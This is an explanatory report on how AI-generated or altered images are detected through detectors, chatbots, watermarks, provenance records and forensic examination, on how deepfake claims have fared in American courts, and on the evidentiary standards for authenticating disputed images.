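The tenant with the photograph of mould could run it through a detector, look for a watermark or origin record, or hand his phone to a forensic examiner. The software checks cost little and occasionally give a clear answer. An examiner can usually learn much more, but costs more than many disputes are worth.

### How a detector learns

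A detector is software that estimates whether AI made or altered a file. Programmers usually train one on large sets of photographs and synthetic images. The detector's neural network gives each image a score from 0 to 1, and training adjusts the network's weights until synthetic images score high and photographs score low. The detector labels an image fake if its score exceeds a threshold, often 0.5.

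The network can use any difference between the real and generated images, even one that nobody can see. Many generators work on a small version of a picture and enlarge it at the end, which can leave faint, regular patterns in the pixels. But the difference may have nothing to do with AI. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) reports a compression bias in *GenImage*, a widely used test collection, and compresses all the generated images to reduce it. A detector trained on such a collection could score well by treating compressed files as real, and would then accept any fake that somebody had compressed.

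Detectors can fail on images from new generators, which may not leave the traces the detectors learned. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition designed around this problem. The organisers gave the teams training pictures from 20 open-source generators, and kept most of the best open-source generators and the commercial ones for the tests.

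They also distorted half of the test pictures in one to five ways, such as blurring or compression. JPEG compression discards fine detail, where many of the traces are. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, and a reposted screenshot may have gone through both. The effect on detection is hard to predict. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) tested a method that checks how accurately part of an image generator can reproduce a picture. Heavy compression made one version worse and another slightly better.

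Teams can train detectors on distorted pictures, but good results take a lot of computing power. One entry, from the payments company Ant International, used two networks with 14 billion weights in total and needed 78 gigabytes of graphics memory to check about two pictures a second.

### Detectors on pictures that really circulated

Detectors can score very high in the laboratory. One algorithm reached 97% on StyleGAN2 faces. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on video, audio and images that had circulated online, a collection they describe as the first of its kind to combine all three. It included 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024, either on X or through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service popular with journalists.

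Each detector's score is the chance that it rates a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random real picture, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Three open-source image detectors had scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on the tests in their original papers, but they scored between 0.52 and 0.56 on the new images. Further training on part of the collection helped only a little.

The best commercial detector was right about 82% of the images. It caught 71% of the fakes, and 99% of the images it flagged were fake. People tend to submit pictures they can't judge for themselves, so the test images are harder to classify than those in an ordinary feed, but probably closer to the ones people argue about. They all contain realistic faces, so the results don't show how well the detectors would work on other pictures, such as a photo of a dented bumper.

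*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the newest test, and it is broader. Its researchers collected 600 AI-made or AI-edited images by following news events and fact-checks, and added 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. They ran 24 programs on them: ten ordinary detectors, six AI models specialised in forensics, and eight general models of the kind behind chatbots. The table shows a selection. The false-alarm figure for the commercial detector is an estimate from Chandra and colleagues' published results.

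| Program | Test | Fakes caught | Real pictures flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best commercial detector | Chandra and colleagues | 71% | About 1% |
| B-Free, the best ordinary detector | Yu and colleagues | 36% | 3% |
| PE-518, an ordinary detector | Yu and colleagues | 23% | 2% |
| UniGenDet, the best forensic model | Yu and colleagues | 45% | 10% |
| FakeVLM, a forensic model | Yu and colleagues | 67% | 50% |
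| Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best general model | Yu and colleagues | 60% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model | Yu and colleagues | 41% | 2% |

The detector PE-518 had averaged 95% on eight earlier collections, giving real and fake pictures equal weight, but here it averaged 61%. Progress on one collection doesn't reliably carry over to the next. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that leading detectors fell towards chance on Chameleon, a set of images that had deceived people. OmniAID, a detector from 2026, reached 94% on Chameleon but only 63% on Yu and colleagues' images.

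The collection includes only fakes that somebody exposed, and fact-checkers tend to pick ones that fooled people, so the scores may understate how well detectors do on everyday synthetic images. The scores also don't cover commercial detectors.

The programs did worst on local edits, which change only part of an image. Yu and colleagues had the original photograph for 20 of the edited images, and for 17 of them most of the programs classified both versions as real. In one, from a Chinese news report, two parked vehicles had been removed from in front of a shop. Somebody had submitted the image to show that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 programs could distinguish it from the original.

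Running several programs on the same picture often doesn't improve detection. Yu and colleagues paired an ordinary detector with a general model and flagged a picture if either did. The pair beat the general model alone in only 35 of 80 combinations, because it also raised the false alarms of both.

### What a 5% false-alarm rate means

Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real photographs. A newspaper runs 10,000 pictures from readers through it, and 100 of them are fake. The detector flags 90 of the fakes and 495 of the 9,900 real photographs. Only 90 of the 585 flagged pictures, or about 15%, are fake.

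With a 5% false-alarm rate, a flagged picture has about a 95% chance of being fake only if half the pictures checked are fake.

When the best commercial detector in Chandra and colleagues' test flagged a picture as fake, it was right 99% of the time, but nearly two-thirds of the pictures in the collection were fake. If only 1% had been fake, roughly four in ten of its flags would have been right.

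A disputed picture should be more likely to be fake than one picked at random from readers' photographs. How much more likely depends on the reason for the dispute, which isn't part of the detector's input.

### Asking a chatbot

Many people now ask a chatbot whether a picture or clip is real. In *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested chatbots on this task for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. They made 20 videos of false news stories with Sora, a video generator that OpenAI has since discontinued, and used a free online tool to remove the moving logo Sora put on them. They then asked three chatbots "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about each video.

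| Chatbot | Failed without the logo | Failed with the logo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok | 95% | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% |

The test used only 20 videos, none of them genuine, so it can't show how often the chatbots would call real footage fake. Refusals to answer counted as failures. ChatGPT's answers included a warning that it was unsuited to the job in 2.5% of tests, and Grok's and Gemini's did in 13% or fewer. An OpenAI spokesman told NewsGuard that ChatGPT can't determine whether content is AI-generated.

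The general models in Yu and colleagues' test did better, but that test used still images and newer models. When the researchers cropped away the surrounding post, the general models caught 12.8 percentage points fewer fakes on average, while the ordinary detectors caught 5 points more. This suggests that the general models had been relying on captions and logos. They also used information about news events. Kimi K3, for example, flagged a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire on the grounds that the sign had survived that wildfire. Models have no such information about a private scene such as a tenant's bedroom wall.

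### Watermarks

A visible watermark, such as Sora's logo, marks a picture as AI-made for any viewer who recognises it. But people can crop it out or paint over it, and a dishonest person could add one to a genuine photograph.

A hidden watermark is a pattern of tiny changes spread across the picture. In a simple version, software raises the brightness of half the pixels by one level and lowers the rest by one level, following a secret pattern. The checker adds up the pixels the pattern raised, subtracts those it lowered, and divides by the number of pixels. An unmarked picture gives a result near zero because the differences cancel out. If brightness typically varies by 50 levels and the picture has a million pixels, chance moves the result by about:

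50 / √1,000,000 = 0.05

In a simple test for a hidden mark, a marked picture gives a result of about 1, which is 20 times the variation expected by chance. Cropping the picture to 10,000 pixels raises that variation to about 0.5, so a result of 1 is no longer conclusive. This example treats each pixel as independent, and Google's SynthID is much more elaborate, but it shows why a hidden mark can survive small changes and not large ones.

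Google has put SynthID watermarks on more than 100 billion images and videos, according to Tarre's *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (2026). OpenAI adopted SynthID for its images in May 2026, alongside origin records. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that a record holds more information but is easy to lose, while a watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. Anyone can check a file for Google's watermarks in Gemini, Search or Chrome, and for OpenAI's on a public web page.

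OpenAI's checker looks only for signs of OpenAI's own tools. If it finds nothing, the picture could still have come from another company's generator or an older OpenAI model, or it could have lost its mark through compression or cropping. Open-weight models may add no mark, and a determined forger may be able to remove one.

Finding a mark is much stronger evidence, but it doesn't establish that an image is forged. OpenAI says a mark shows only that one of its tools probably processed the file, not how much the tool changed. A tenant who asks ChatGPT to brighten a dark photograph of mould could therefore give his landlord a reason to call it AI-made. Someone could also deliberately run a genuine picture through such a tool to discredit it. Checkers can be inconsistent too. Google's checker first found an AI edit in the White House picture of Levy Armstrong and later classified the same picture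 as authentic.

### How a provenance record works

Watermarks identify synthetic images, while provenance records can also support a claim that an image is real. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. The records appear to users under the name Content Credentials.

When someone takes a picture, the camera calculates a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the image data changes. It puts the hash in a record with details such as the time and the type of device, and signs the record with a private key, a secret number that should never leave the camera. A certificate from a recognised authority confirms that the key belongs to a genuine device.

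If the photographer then crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds and signs a second record. The new record lists the edit, refers to the camera's record and contains a hash of the cropped picture.

To check the file, a viewer's software recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the latest record. It then confirms who signed by using a public key, which matches the private one but can't create signatures, and checks the certificate against a list of trusted authorities. If somebody has altered the picture with a program that ignores the standard, the hashes don't match and the check fails.

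Support for origin records has spread unevenly. Leica and Nikon began adding it in 2022 and Sony and Fujifilm in 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025). In May 2026 Canon began offering news organisations a system that works with two of its professional cameras (Canon, 2026). Google's Pixel 10 phones attach a signed record to every picture taken in their camera app (Lynch and Hanna, *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, 2025). When Samsung's Galaxy S25 came out in 2025, it added records only to pictures that its owner had edited with AI. Google Search can read the records.

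Apple took a different approach with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026. *Apple explains how the iPhone 18 Pro's new Reference Image camera mode works* (Mendes, 2026) reports that the company considers C2PA and similar standards vulnerable to compromise. In Reference Image mode, the camera's sensor signs every pixel, according to iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative' for iPhone 18 Pro* (2026). The phone keeps the result as an unalterable reference with a secure timestamp, which can be compared with any later edit. Users have to turn the mode on, so most iPhone pictures won't have a reference.

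A missing origin record doesn't prove whether an image is real or fake. Most people's phones don't attach a signed record to pictures, and a screenshot or an upload can strip the record from a picture that had one.

A valid origin record shows that a particular kind of device captured the picture and that the file hasn't changed since, apart from the edits it lists. But a forger can display an AI-generated picture on a good screen and photograph it with a signing camera. Apple guarantees a real photograph, captured by a real sensor in a specific period, which would also be true of a photograph of a screen. Reflections, a visible pixel grid or data about distance might expose the trick. A signature also can't show that a tenant's photograph of mould was taken in his own flat and not in his neighbour's.

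### What a forensic examiner does

A careful examiner starts by asking for the original file and copies it without opening it in an ordinary program that might change it. A hash of the copy lets the other side confirm later that both sides have the same data.

The examiner then reads the metadata, which may include the time, the camera model, the exposure settings and the location. Free software can change all of these, so metadata that fits the story is only weak evidence for it. Metadata that doesn't fit is worth investigating, though a wrong date may only mean that the camera's clock was wrong.

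A file's structure is harder to imitate. Camera models and editing programs differ in how they compress pictures and order the stored data. If a file supposedly came straight from a phone but has the structure of an editing program's output, somebody has saved it again. That may be evidence of forgery, or the owner may have rotated the picture. The examiner can also look for the faint noise pattern that tiny flaws in a camera's sensor leave in its pictures, and compare it with the pattern in other pictures from the same camera. Compression and heavy processing inside modern phones make this comparison less reliable.

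The phone said to have taken a picture is usually the best evidence of whether the picture is real. When a phone takes a picture, it also creates a database entry, a thumbnail and often a backup copy. Other pictures taken just before and after may show the same room, and location records may place the phone there. A picture generated elsewhere and saved to the phone would normally leave different traces, such as a download. To make a forgery fit, the forger would have to alter many records consistently, some of them on other companies' computers, and few people who can write a prompt could do that.

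Examiners also look beyond the device. Chandra and colleagues' seven labellers looked for visible faults in each picture, searched for earlier copies and read fact-checkers' reports. Their leader rechecked a sample of 269 images and disagreed with 9% of the labels. In each of those cases, one of them had labelled the image "real" or "fake" and the other thought the evidence was too weak to decide. The researchers infer that analysts are at least 90% accurate, but people who use the same method can agree and still be wrong.

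Examining a phone takes hours of skilled work. A hypothetical examiner who charged $300 an hour and needed ten hours to copy the phone, analyse it and write a report would bill $3,000, three times the value of a $1,000 claim. The owner also has to hand over a phone full of private messages.

Sometimes the examination is impossible. The owner may have lost, sold or reset the phone, or may refuse to unlock it. The picture may come from an anonymous account, or survive only as a screenshot or a compressed copy from a messaging app.

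### Choosing a method

| Method | What a positive result shows | What a negative result shows | Who can use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detector | The picture resembles known synthetic ones. The flag may well be wrong if fakes are rare | Little, especially for local edits and new generators | Anyone, though the largest need costly hardware |
| Chatbot | It found a clue, such as a logo or a conflict with the news | Very little | Anyone |
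| Visible watermark | The named generator probably made the picture | Almost nothing | Anyone who recognises the mark |
| Hidden watermark | One company's tool probably processed the file, to an unknown extent | That company's checker found no mark | Anyone with access to the checker |
| Provenance record | A particular device or program signed this version | Nothing if the record is missing. If the check fails, the file or record may have changed | Anyone, if the device signed the picture and the record survived |
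| Examination of the file | Someone edited or resaved it | The file fits its claimed source, which a skilled forger might imitate | An expert with the original file |
| Examination of the device | The phone's records fit a picture taken on it at that time | Someone may have imported or altered the picture, or the records may be gone | An expert with the phone and its owner's consent or a court order |

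The cheapest methods mostly help to show that a picture is fake, but a tenant who photographs mould on his wall needs to show that his picture is real. He can make that easier by keeping the original file and the phone, and by emailing the picture to the landlord on the day he takes it. The email puts a dated copy on computers he doesn't control. It can't prove that the mould was there, but it gives the landlord a chance to inspect the wall before anyone repaints it.

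## How often have deepfakes, or false claims of deepfakes, reached the courts?

Parties in American federal courts have rarely asked a judge to reject an item as a deepfake, and when they have, they have usually offered little evidence. The few proven forgeries were crude or were discovered through something other than the picture.

### What federal judges reported

The best count comes from the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency. Daniel Capra, a law professor who advises the committee that drafts changes to the federal rules of evidence, attached the Center's results to a memo for the committee, *Deepfakes and Draft Rule 901(c)* (Capra, 2026).

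In January 2026 the Center sent a questionnaire to all federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges and to the judges of two specialised courts, and 931 (45%) replied. Of the 929 who answered the main question, only 15 had ever seen a litigant challenge a video, photograph or recording as a deepfake. Ten of them had seen one challenge in 2024 and 2025, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four, for a total of 24 to 28 challenges, mostly in civil cases. If the judges who didn't reply had the same experience, about 33 of the roughly 2,070 judges would have seen a challenge.

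Even 15 may be too many. The Center asked these judges for case names and traced four cases. In a New York case, a party disputed whether a video was AI-made but filed its expert's report too late, so the judge wrote little about the merits. In an Illinois trial, the lawyers argued about a zoomed-in clip of a video the court had already admitted. A Texas case involved false evidence that the court had never ruled on, and the fourth case had no dispute about evidence on its docket. The New York order dates from 2023 and the Illinois trial from 2022, so some judges may have counted cases from before the two years in question.

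The survey can't show how many fakes went unchallenged. The person best placed to expose a fake is usually someone who was there, like the Kentucky father who doubted the picture of the prescription bottle. But an insurer looking at a photograph of a dented bumper didn't see the collision, and a defendant who never comes to court doesn't challenge the evidence.

The Center also didn't survey state judges, so it would not have counted the Kentucky case. State judges hear most American divorces, evictions and small claims, the disputes in which a party is most likely to rely on phone pictures and least likely to be able to pay an expert.

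None of the questions asked whether a challenged item turned out to be fake, so the total mixes justified challenges with baseless ones.

Of the 17 judges who described how they had handled a challenge, eight had required the challenger to show some reason for doubt before they looked further, and nine had not. (Two of the 17 had left the main question blank.) Among judges who had never seen a challenge, 82% expected to require such a showing. They were also more likely to want the rules amended, at 55% compared with five of the 15 who had dealt with a challenge. Fifteen judges are too few to show that experience changes judges' views, but most of them apparently managed with the existing rules.

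### The videos in Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield

The best-documented American case of deepfake evidence comes from a state court in Alameda County, California. Maridol Mendones and her fellow plaintiffs, who had no lawyer, were suing the property company Cushman & Wakefield. In March 2025 they asked Judge Victoria Kolakowski for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, and filed exhibits in support. Austin, in *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions*, lists nine exhibits that the judge suspected were made or altered with AI.

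Two of the exhibits, 6A and 6C, were videos in which a witness named Geri Haas seemed to testify. Exhibit 36 appeared to be a genuine recording of Haas, so the judge could compare them. The woman in the suspect videos looked somewhat like Haas, but her accent, rhythm, gestures and word choice were very different. She spoke in a monotone without pausing where a person would, and her mouth movements didn't match her words. The footage also looped, according to EDRM, an organisation that sets standards for handling electronic evidence.

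The judge also concluded that someone had stitched a man into photographs from a Ring doorbell camera, because he was in colour and the background was black and white. Ordinary photo-editing software could have done that, so the photographs are weaker evidence of AI than the videos.

At a hearing on 12 June, Mendones said that some of the witnesses in the suspect exhibits were dead or unreachable. This made the judge more suspicious, since nobody could ask those witnesses whether they had made the recordings. On 11 July the judge ordered the plaintiffs to answer questions about the exhibits, submit declarations and explain why she shouldn't end the case.

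Mendones tried to shift the blame for the video testimony to Haas. The judge examined the metadata of exhibit 6A, according to Austin's article in eDiscovery Today (2025). If the metadata were accurate, someone had filmed the video with the rear camera of an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5. Apple's AI features require iOS 18 and a much newer phone, so the old phone could not have used them to make the video.

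That reasoning rules out only Apple's features. Someone could have made the video with another company's software and loaded it onto the phone. The stored data describe a camera recording a scene, so they must be wrong if software generated the video, unless somebody filmed a screen. The data are therefore good evidence that the plaintiffs' account was unreliable, but they don't show who made the video. The comparison with the genuine recording is stronger evidence that the video was fake.

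On 9 September 2025 the judge found that exhibits 6A and 6C were deepfakes and dismissed the case. She considered fines too light and a referral for criminal prosecution too severe (PilieroMazza, *Artificial Intelligence or Artificial Interference*). She dismissed the case "with prejudice", which means the plaintiffs can't bring the same claims again (Practice Source, *What happens when AI deepfakes fool a judge?*). The plaintiffs asked her to reconsider, arguing that she had not proved that AI made the video, and she refused on 6 November (Briefly, *Judge Horrified as Lawyers Submit Evidence in Court That Was Faked*). Briefly's headline is wrong about the lawyers, since the plaintiffs filed the exhibits themselves.

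Judge Kolakowski still suspected other exhibits but wrote that she lacked "the time, funding, or technical expertise" to test them. The two proven deepfakes were enough for her to end the case. If the plaintiffs had filed only the less obvious exhibits, she would have had to decide on much weaker grounds.

The case is poor evidence that judges can catch fakes. Capra calls the videos some of the worst deepfakes ever, and the judge had a genuine recording of the same woman for comparison. A more restrained forger using a late 2026 image generator would have left the judge fewer clues.

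### When a party only says that a recording is fake

In the other recent cases Capra describes, someone alleged or suggested that a recording was a deepfake, and no court found that it was. Most of these cases concern video or audio, but a party could make the same allegation about a photograph, and the other side would have to do much the same work to answer it.

In *DeMissie v. Ford*, a 2026 case in Nevada, a man sued a casino after a scuffle with its security staff. He claimed that someone had inserted words he never said into police body-camera and casino surveillance footage. As evidence, he pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the surveillance video. He wanted the judge to penalise the other side for tampering with evidence, so he had to show that tampering was more likely than not.

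The police answered with a declaration from their systems administrator that the department could not add sound or pictures to the original footage. The casino's owner supplied a forensic analyst's report that its files were authentic. The judge then watched the surveillance footage and saw no sign of alteration. The man offered nothing in reply, and the judge held that his personal belief was not enough.

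Answering a claim that took almost no effort to make required an official's declaration, an expert's report and some of a judge's time. The same allegation could do much more harm to the tenant with the mouldy wall.

In *Burnley v. Valentin*, a 2026 Virginia case about a settlement agreement, the plaintiff said that the voice in a recorded phone call was the defendant's, and the defendant said that it was a deepfake. The judge held a hearing and accepted the recording after hearing from someone who knew the defendant's voice.

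Capra doubts that this should be enough, because a good voice clone can fool people who know the speaker, much as Kramer and colleagues' synthetic celebrities fooled viewers. The ruling therefore shows that the plaintiff met a low standard of proof, but it is weaker evidence that the defendant lied.

In *United States v. Martinez*, a 2026 criminal case in California, the defendant claimed that wiretap recordings were altered or AI-made, and asked to inspect the recording equipment in the hope of proving it. The judge refused because the government could authenticate the recordings by showing that its recording process was accurate, but said the defendant could still take his argument to the jury. The claim did little to hinder the government at that stage, but Capra considers the result poor because the jury might later hear an allegation with no evidence behind it.

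Courts do not rule on every such allegation. In *Bryan v. City of Philadelphia*, also from 2026, a man claimed that the state had used AI-manipulated body-camera footage to convict him. The court disposed of the case without needing to decide whether the footage was real, because he had brought some claims too late and others in the wrong kind of proceeding.

Deepfake claims have also reached state courts. In *State v. Amyda*, an Iowa appeal court rejected a defendant's unsupported deepfake claim. In *Matter of M.S.*, New York's highest court excluded videos partly because they might have been deepfakes.

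Prosecutors can wrongly allege a deepfake. In the Pennsylvania cheerleader case, they backed away from that claim at a preliminary hearing, according to The Daily Dot's *Case against ‘deepfake mom’ falls apart after prosecutors backtrack*.

### An informant's false evidence in Texas

The Federal Judicial Center identified one case in the Western District of Texas, where a grand jury indicted an innocent person based on false audiovisual evidence that an informant had given the government. Prosecutors later asked the court to dismiss the indictment and gave no explanation. The informant pleaded guilty to obstructing justice. The details emerged in open court only at the informant's sentencing in *United States v. Hernandez* on 21 January 2026.

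MEXC's *A Confidential Informant's Deepfake Indicted An Innocent Person*, a repost of a Forbes article by Lars Daniel, calls the evidence a deepfake. The Center's researchers, who had the audio of the sentencing hearing, describe it only as false. The informant might have used AI, but might equally have staged a recording or made a cheapfake. The researchers mention the case because one of the judges who reported deepfake challenges named it, which suggests that AI was used but doesn't establish it.

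Daniel also writes that nobody in the original prosecution challenged the material as a deepfake, and that the defence didn't have the file when it mattered. The record contains no ruling on whether the evidence was authentic. A search of court decisions for deepfakes would miss this case, even though the false evidence had led to criminal charges.

This case is more troubling than *Mendones* because the fake evidence got past investigators and a grand jury before prosecutors discovered it. A grand jury hears the prosecution's case without the defence present, so the accused, who knew the events were false, had no chance to say so. But it is one case, and the public record doesn't show how good the fake was or how prosecutors discovered it.

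### An acquittal in New Hampshire

Prosecutors in New Hampshire had to prove that a recording was fake because making it was the alleged crime. Since January 2025 it has been a felony there to knowingly create, distribute or present a deepfake of an identifiable person in order to embarrass, harass or otherwise harm them. The law covers any digital alteration of a face, body or voice that makes people appear to say or do something they didn't, so prosecutors don't have to prove that someone used AI.

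On 14 February 2025 Jaxen Cole, known online for motorcycle stunts, posted body-camera footage of himself talking to an officer at the Laconia police station, with a caption asking whether the officer would be his valentine. In the clip, the officer asks why Cole had taken off up a hill, then praises his riding and says he enjoys his videos. Prosecutors alleged Cole had digitally changed the officer's voice, according to The Laconia Daily Sun. In September 2025 a grand jury indicted him on two felony counts. A court spokesperson confirmed the case was the first under the law.

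Cole rejected a plea offer. His lawyer argued before trial that the clip was satire or parody, which the federal and state constitutions protect. In September 2026 a jury found him not guilty on both counts, Martin reported in *Jury finds internet personality not guilty on felony deepfake charges*.

Sandle (2026), in *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap*, presents the verdict as a sign of how hard it is to prove that content is AI-generated. That is possible, but the police had the original body-camera footage, which is much better evidence of alteration than any detector's score. The jurors may have doubted that Cole meant to harm the officer, or accepted that the clip was a joke. Juries ordinarily give no reasons, so we can't tell from the acquittal which explanation is right.

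Proof that something is fake doesn't by itself make its creator guilty of a crime. In June 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted Steve Kramer, a political operative who openly admitted commissioning robocalls with an AI-made imitation of Joe Biden's voice, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

New Hampshire's law also covers the kind of harm done in the Texas case. If a deepfake's content leads to the arrest of the person it shows, its maker commits a separate felony and must pay that person's legal costs, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *Title LXII*.

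### Which has been more common?

Unsupported claims of deepfakes appear more often in recent American court decisions than proven deepfakes. Of the seven cases in Capra's memo, *Mendones* is the only one in which the court found a deepfake. In the other six, a party alleged a deepfake or the possibility arose, but no court found that the item was fake. Capra chose cases that bear on a possible change to the rules, so they can't give a reliable ratio.

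The courts did not find all six claims false. The Nevada judge found no sign of tampering, but the Philadelphia court never considered the question, and the California judge left it for trial. A party may also sincerely believe a mistaken claim. "Unsupported" describes most of these claims better than "false".

Court decisions also record claims that a picture is a deepfake much more reliably than they record forgeries. Suppose, as an invented example, parties submit 200 forged pictures in a year and falsely call 50 genuine ones deepfakes. If opponents challenge only a tenth of the forgeries, judges will see 20 justified challenges and 50 false ones. False claims would then seem more than twice as common as forgeries, although forgeries were four times as common.

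Some false claims leave no record either. Daniel writes that parties already use the cost of authenticating a genuine recording as leverage in settlement talks. A landlord who threatens to call the mould picture AI-made may get a cheaper settlement without making the claim to a judge.

Federal judges had probably seen few deepfake challenges by the beginning of 2026, and unsupported claims of deepfakes seem to outnumber proven ones in the decisions that Capra collected. Nobody yet knows whether forgeries or false claims are actually more common. To find out, researchers would have to randomly sample exhibits from ordinary state-court files and check them against the phones and records they came from.

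## What must a party prove before a judge admits a disputed image?

Before a jury can see a photograph, the party offering it, called the proponent, must authenticate it by giving the judge some reason to think it is what the party says it is. American courts require very little evidence at this stage and leave the jury to decide whether to believe the picture. In 2026 the highest courts of New York and Iowa disagreed about how much evidence is enough when software can forge a recording. That year, the committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence considered a special rule for deepfakes.

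### The standard in federal courts

Federal Rule of Evidence 901(a) requires "evidence sufficient to support a finding" that the item is what the proponent claims. The jury would make that finding. The judge asks only whether a reasonable juror could conclude from the evidence offered that the image is more likely than not genuine, so a judge who thinks it is probably fake may still have to admit it.

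On most other questions about evidence, such as whether a conversation with a lawyer is privileged, the judge personally decides what is more likely than not under Rule 104(a). Rule 104(b) covers facts that matter only if some other fact is true. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, sets out the two standards in its May agenda. A photograph of mould helps a tenant only if it shows his own wall, so its authenticity falls under Rule 104(b).

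Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40% chance that a photograph is genuine, but accepts that a sensible juror could put the chance at 60%. The judge would admit the photograph under Rule 104(b) but exclude it under Rule 104(a). The argument over deepfake rules is largely about which of these two rules should apply to a disputed picture.

The committee's agenda criticizes the distinction between the two standards and calls the lower one "grounded in illogic". If one fact matters only when another is true, the second usually matters only when the first is true as well. The committee was considering amendments to both parts of Rule 104.

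### Ways to meet it

Rule 901(b) gives examples of sufficient evidence. A witness who saw the scene can testify that the photograph shows it accurately, even if somebody else took the picture. The proponent can instead rely on the image's distinctive characteristics, such as its contents and appearance, together with the circumstances. For a picture from an automatic camera, the proponent can describe the system and show that it produces accurate results. Rule 902 also allows a qualified person to certify in writing that a file came from a reliable electronic process, or that a copy has the same hash as the original.

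Courts admit most phone pictures on the testimony of a witness, usually the person who wants the court to believe the picture. The Kentucky mother's testimony about the urgent care visit was enough for the court to admit the picture of the prescription bottle. Hruska (2026), in *Ensuring Digital Integrity*, criticizes the same practice for messages and social media posts in Iowa criminal cases, where a witness's testimony about what a message said can be enough to authenticate it. She wants Iowa's courts to raise the standard.

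Judges sometimes accept even less proof. In the Eighth Circuit's *United States of America v. Bailey Belt*, a criminal case about a victim run over by a car, the trial court admitted footage from a home security camera although nobody had testified about the type of camera or how its software worked. The police had got the footage from a relative of a potential suspect. Parts of it were missing, including a stretch of more than 22 minutes, and it didn't show the car hitting the victim. In July 2026 the appeals court refused to rehear the case. A dissenting judge argued that missing footage on this scale needs an explanation, and that courts should demand more now that AI can generate video.

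### Admission and weight

A judge can admit a picture without finding it genuine. The opponent can still cross-examine the witness, call an expert and tell the jury that the picture is a forgery, and the jurors can give it no weight. The judge can also exclude an authenticated picture under Rule 403 if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence.

In a trial without a jury, the same judge decides whether to admit the picture and how much weight to give it. The distinction still matters on appeal. Appeal judges usually defer to the trial judge's view of how convincing the evidence was, but if they decide that the picture was inadmissible, they remove it from the case. New York's highest court did that to three videos in February 2026.

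### Matter of M.S.

Erie County had accused a mother of failing to protect her daughter from sexual abuse by the mother's live-in partner. The county's only evidence of the abuse was three videos dated summer 2019, when the daughter was 14. FBI agents had found them on the computer of a man in Syracuse, who said he had hacked into a home security camera and saved some of the footage. He never testified, and neither did the mother, her partner or the daughter, who had denied the abuse in an interview.

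The county relied on two officers instead. An FBI agent explained how he had found the videos and said he had noticed no signs of tampering. A state police investigator testified that the living room in the videos matched the one he had visited. The mother had also identified her partner and her daughter in stills from the videos. The family court admitted the videos and found that the mother had abused both her children, the second because of what had happened to the first.

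The Court of Appeals reversed by four votes to three. Wilson (2026), writing for the majority in *Matter of M.S. (M.H.)*, compared the case with *People v. Patterson*, a 1999 decision about a grocery store robbery. In *Patterson*, the police collected the surveillance tape from the store's owner two weeks after the crime, and an officer confirmed that it showed the store's layout, but the court held that this was not enough. The county's evidence was weaker, because the videos came from a man who faced prosecution and had cut them from a longer recording about two and a half years earlier.

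The matching room did not help either. A forger often starts from real footage and changes only the part that matters, so a correct sofa shows that the room is real but is weak evidence that the event happened. Wilson also found the FBI agent's answer insufficient. Nobody had asked the agent whether he had looked for tampering, what tools he had used, or whether he was trained to detect it.

The majority held that the county had the burden of showing the videos were reliable and hadn't met it, but did not find that they were fake. The county might have met that burden by asking the agent better questions or by getting testimony from the hacker, though the record shows no attempt to get that testimony. No later examination can settle whether the videos were fake, because the family court ordered them destroyed in 2024, while the mother's request to appeal was pending.

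### The dissents

Judge Shirley Troutman objected that nobody had used the word "deepfake" at the trial. The lawyers had complained about the gap in time and suggested the videos might have been "heavily altered". The mother argued only on appeal that the room and the people were real but the abuse was invented. If a party can raise that theory with no evidence, Troutman wrote, the other side has to disprove it, and child protection agencies often can't afford the few experts who could help.

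Troutman also pointed to the remark in *Patterson* that reasonable inferences can ordinarily authenticate a recording. In her view, the court had reversed that case on another ground and merely noted that the record so far was inadequate.

Judge Madeline Singas, who wrote separately, relied on details a forger could hardly have known. Police found objects from the videos in the partner's bedroom, which he kept locked and which had no camera. In one video he asks the daughter about a recent injection, and records showed she had received two vaccinations shortly before the video's date.

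A detail supports a recording only if it would appear more often in genuine recordings than in forged ones. If a forger works from real footage of a living room, the sofa will appear in the forgery too, so it isn't evidence that the event happened. Suppose, with invented figures, that a remark about an injection on the right date would occur in one genuine recording in 20 but only one forgery in 1,000. The remark is then 50 times as likely in a genuine recording, and someone who began at even odds should end at 50 to 1 that the recording is genuine. Wilson's argument about real settings explains why the sofa isn't evidence, but his opinion doesn't discuss the remark about the injection.

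Singas also argued that the forgery was technically impossible. By 2022, she wrote, software could convincingly change a person's face in a video of a real event, but experimental programs that generated whole videos produced frames of no more than 128 by 128 pixels. Wilson replied that deepfake tools had been widely available since 2017 and that the question was irrelevant because the county had the burden. Singas's factual argument is stronger. The face-swapping programs of 2019 needed a recording of somebody doing the act, and in this case that recording would have had to be made in the same living room. Her argument will apply to fewer recordings as time passes, because the date of a video made in 2026 does not rule out forgery in this way.

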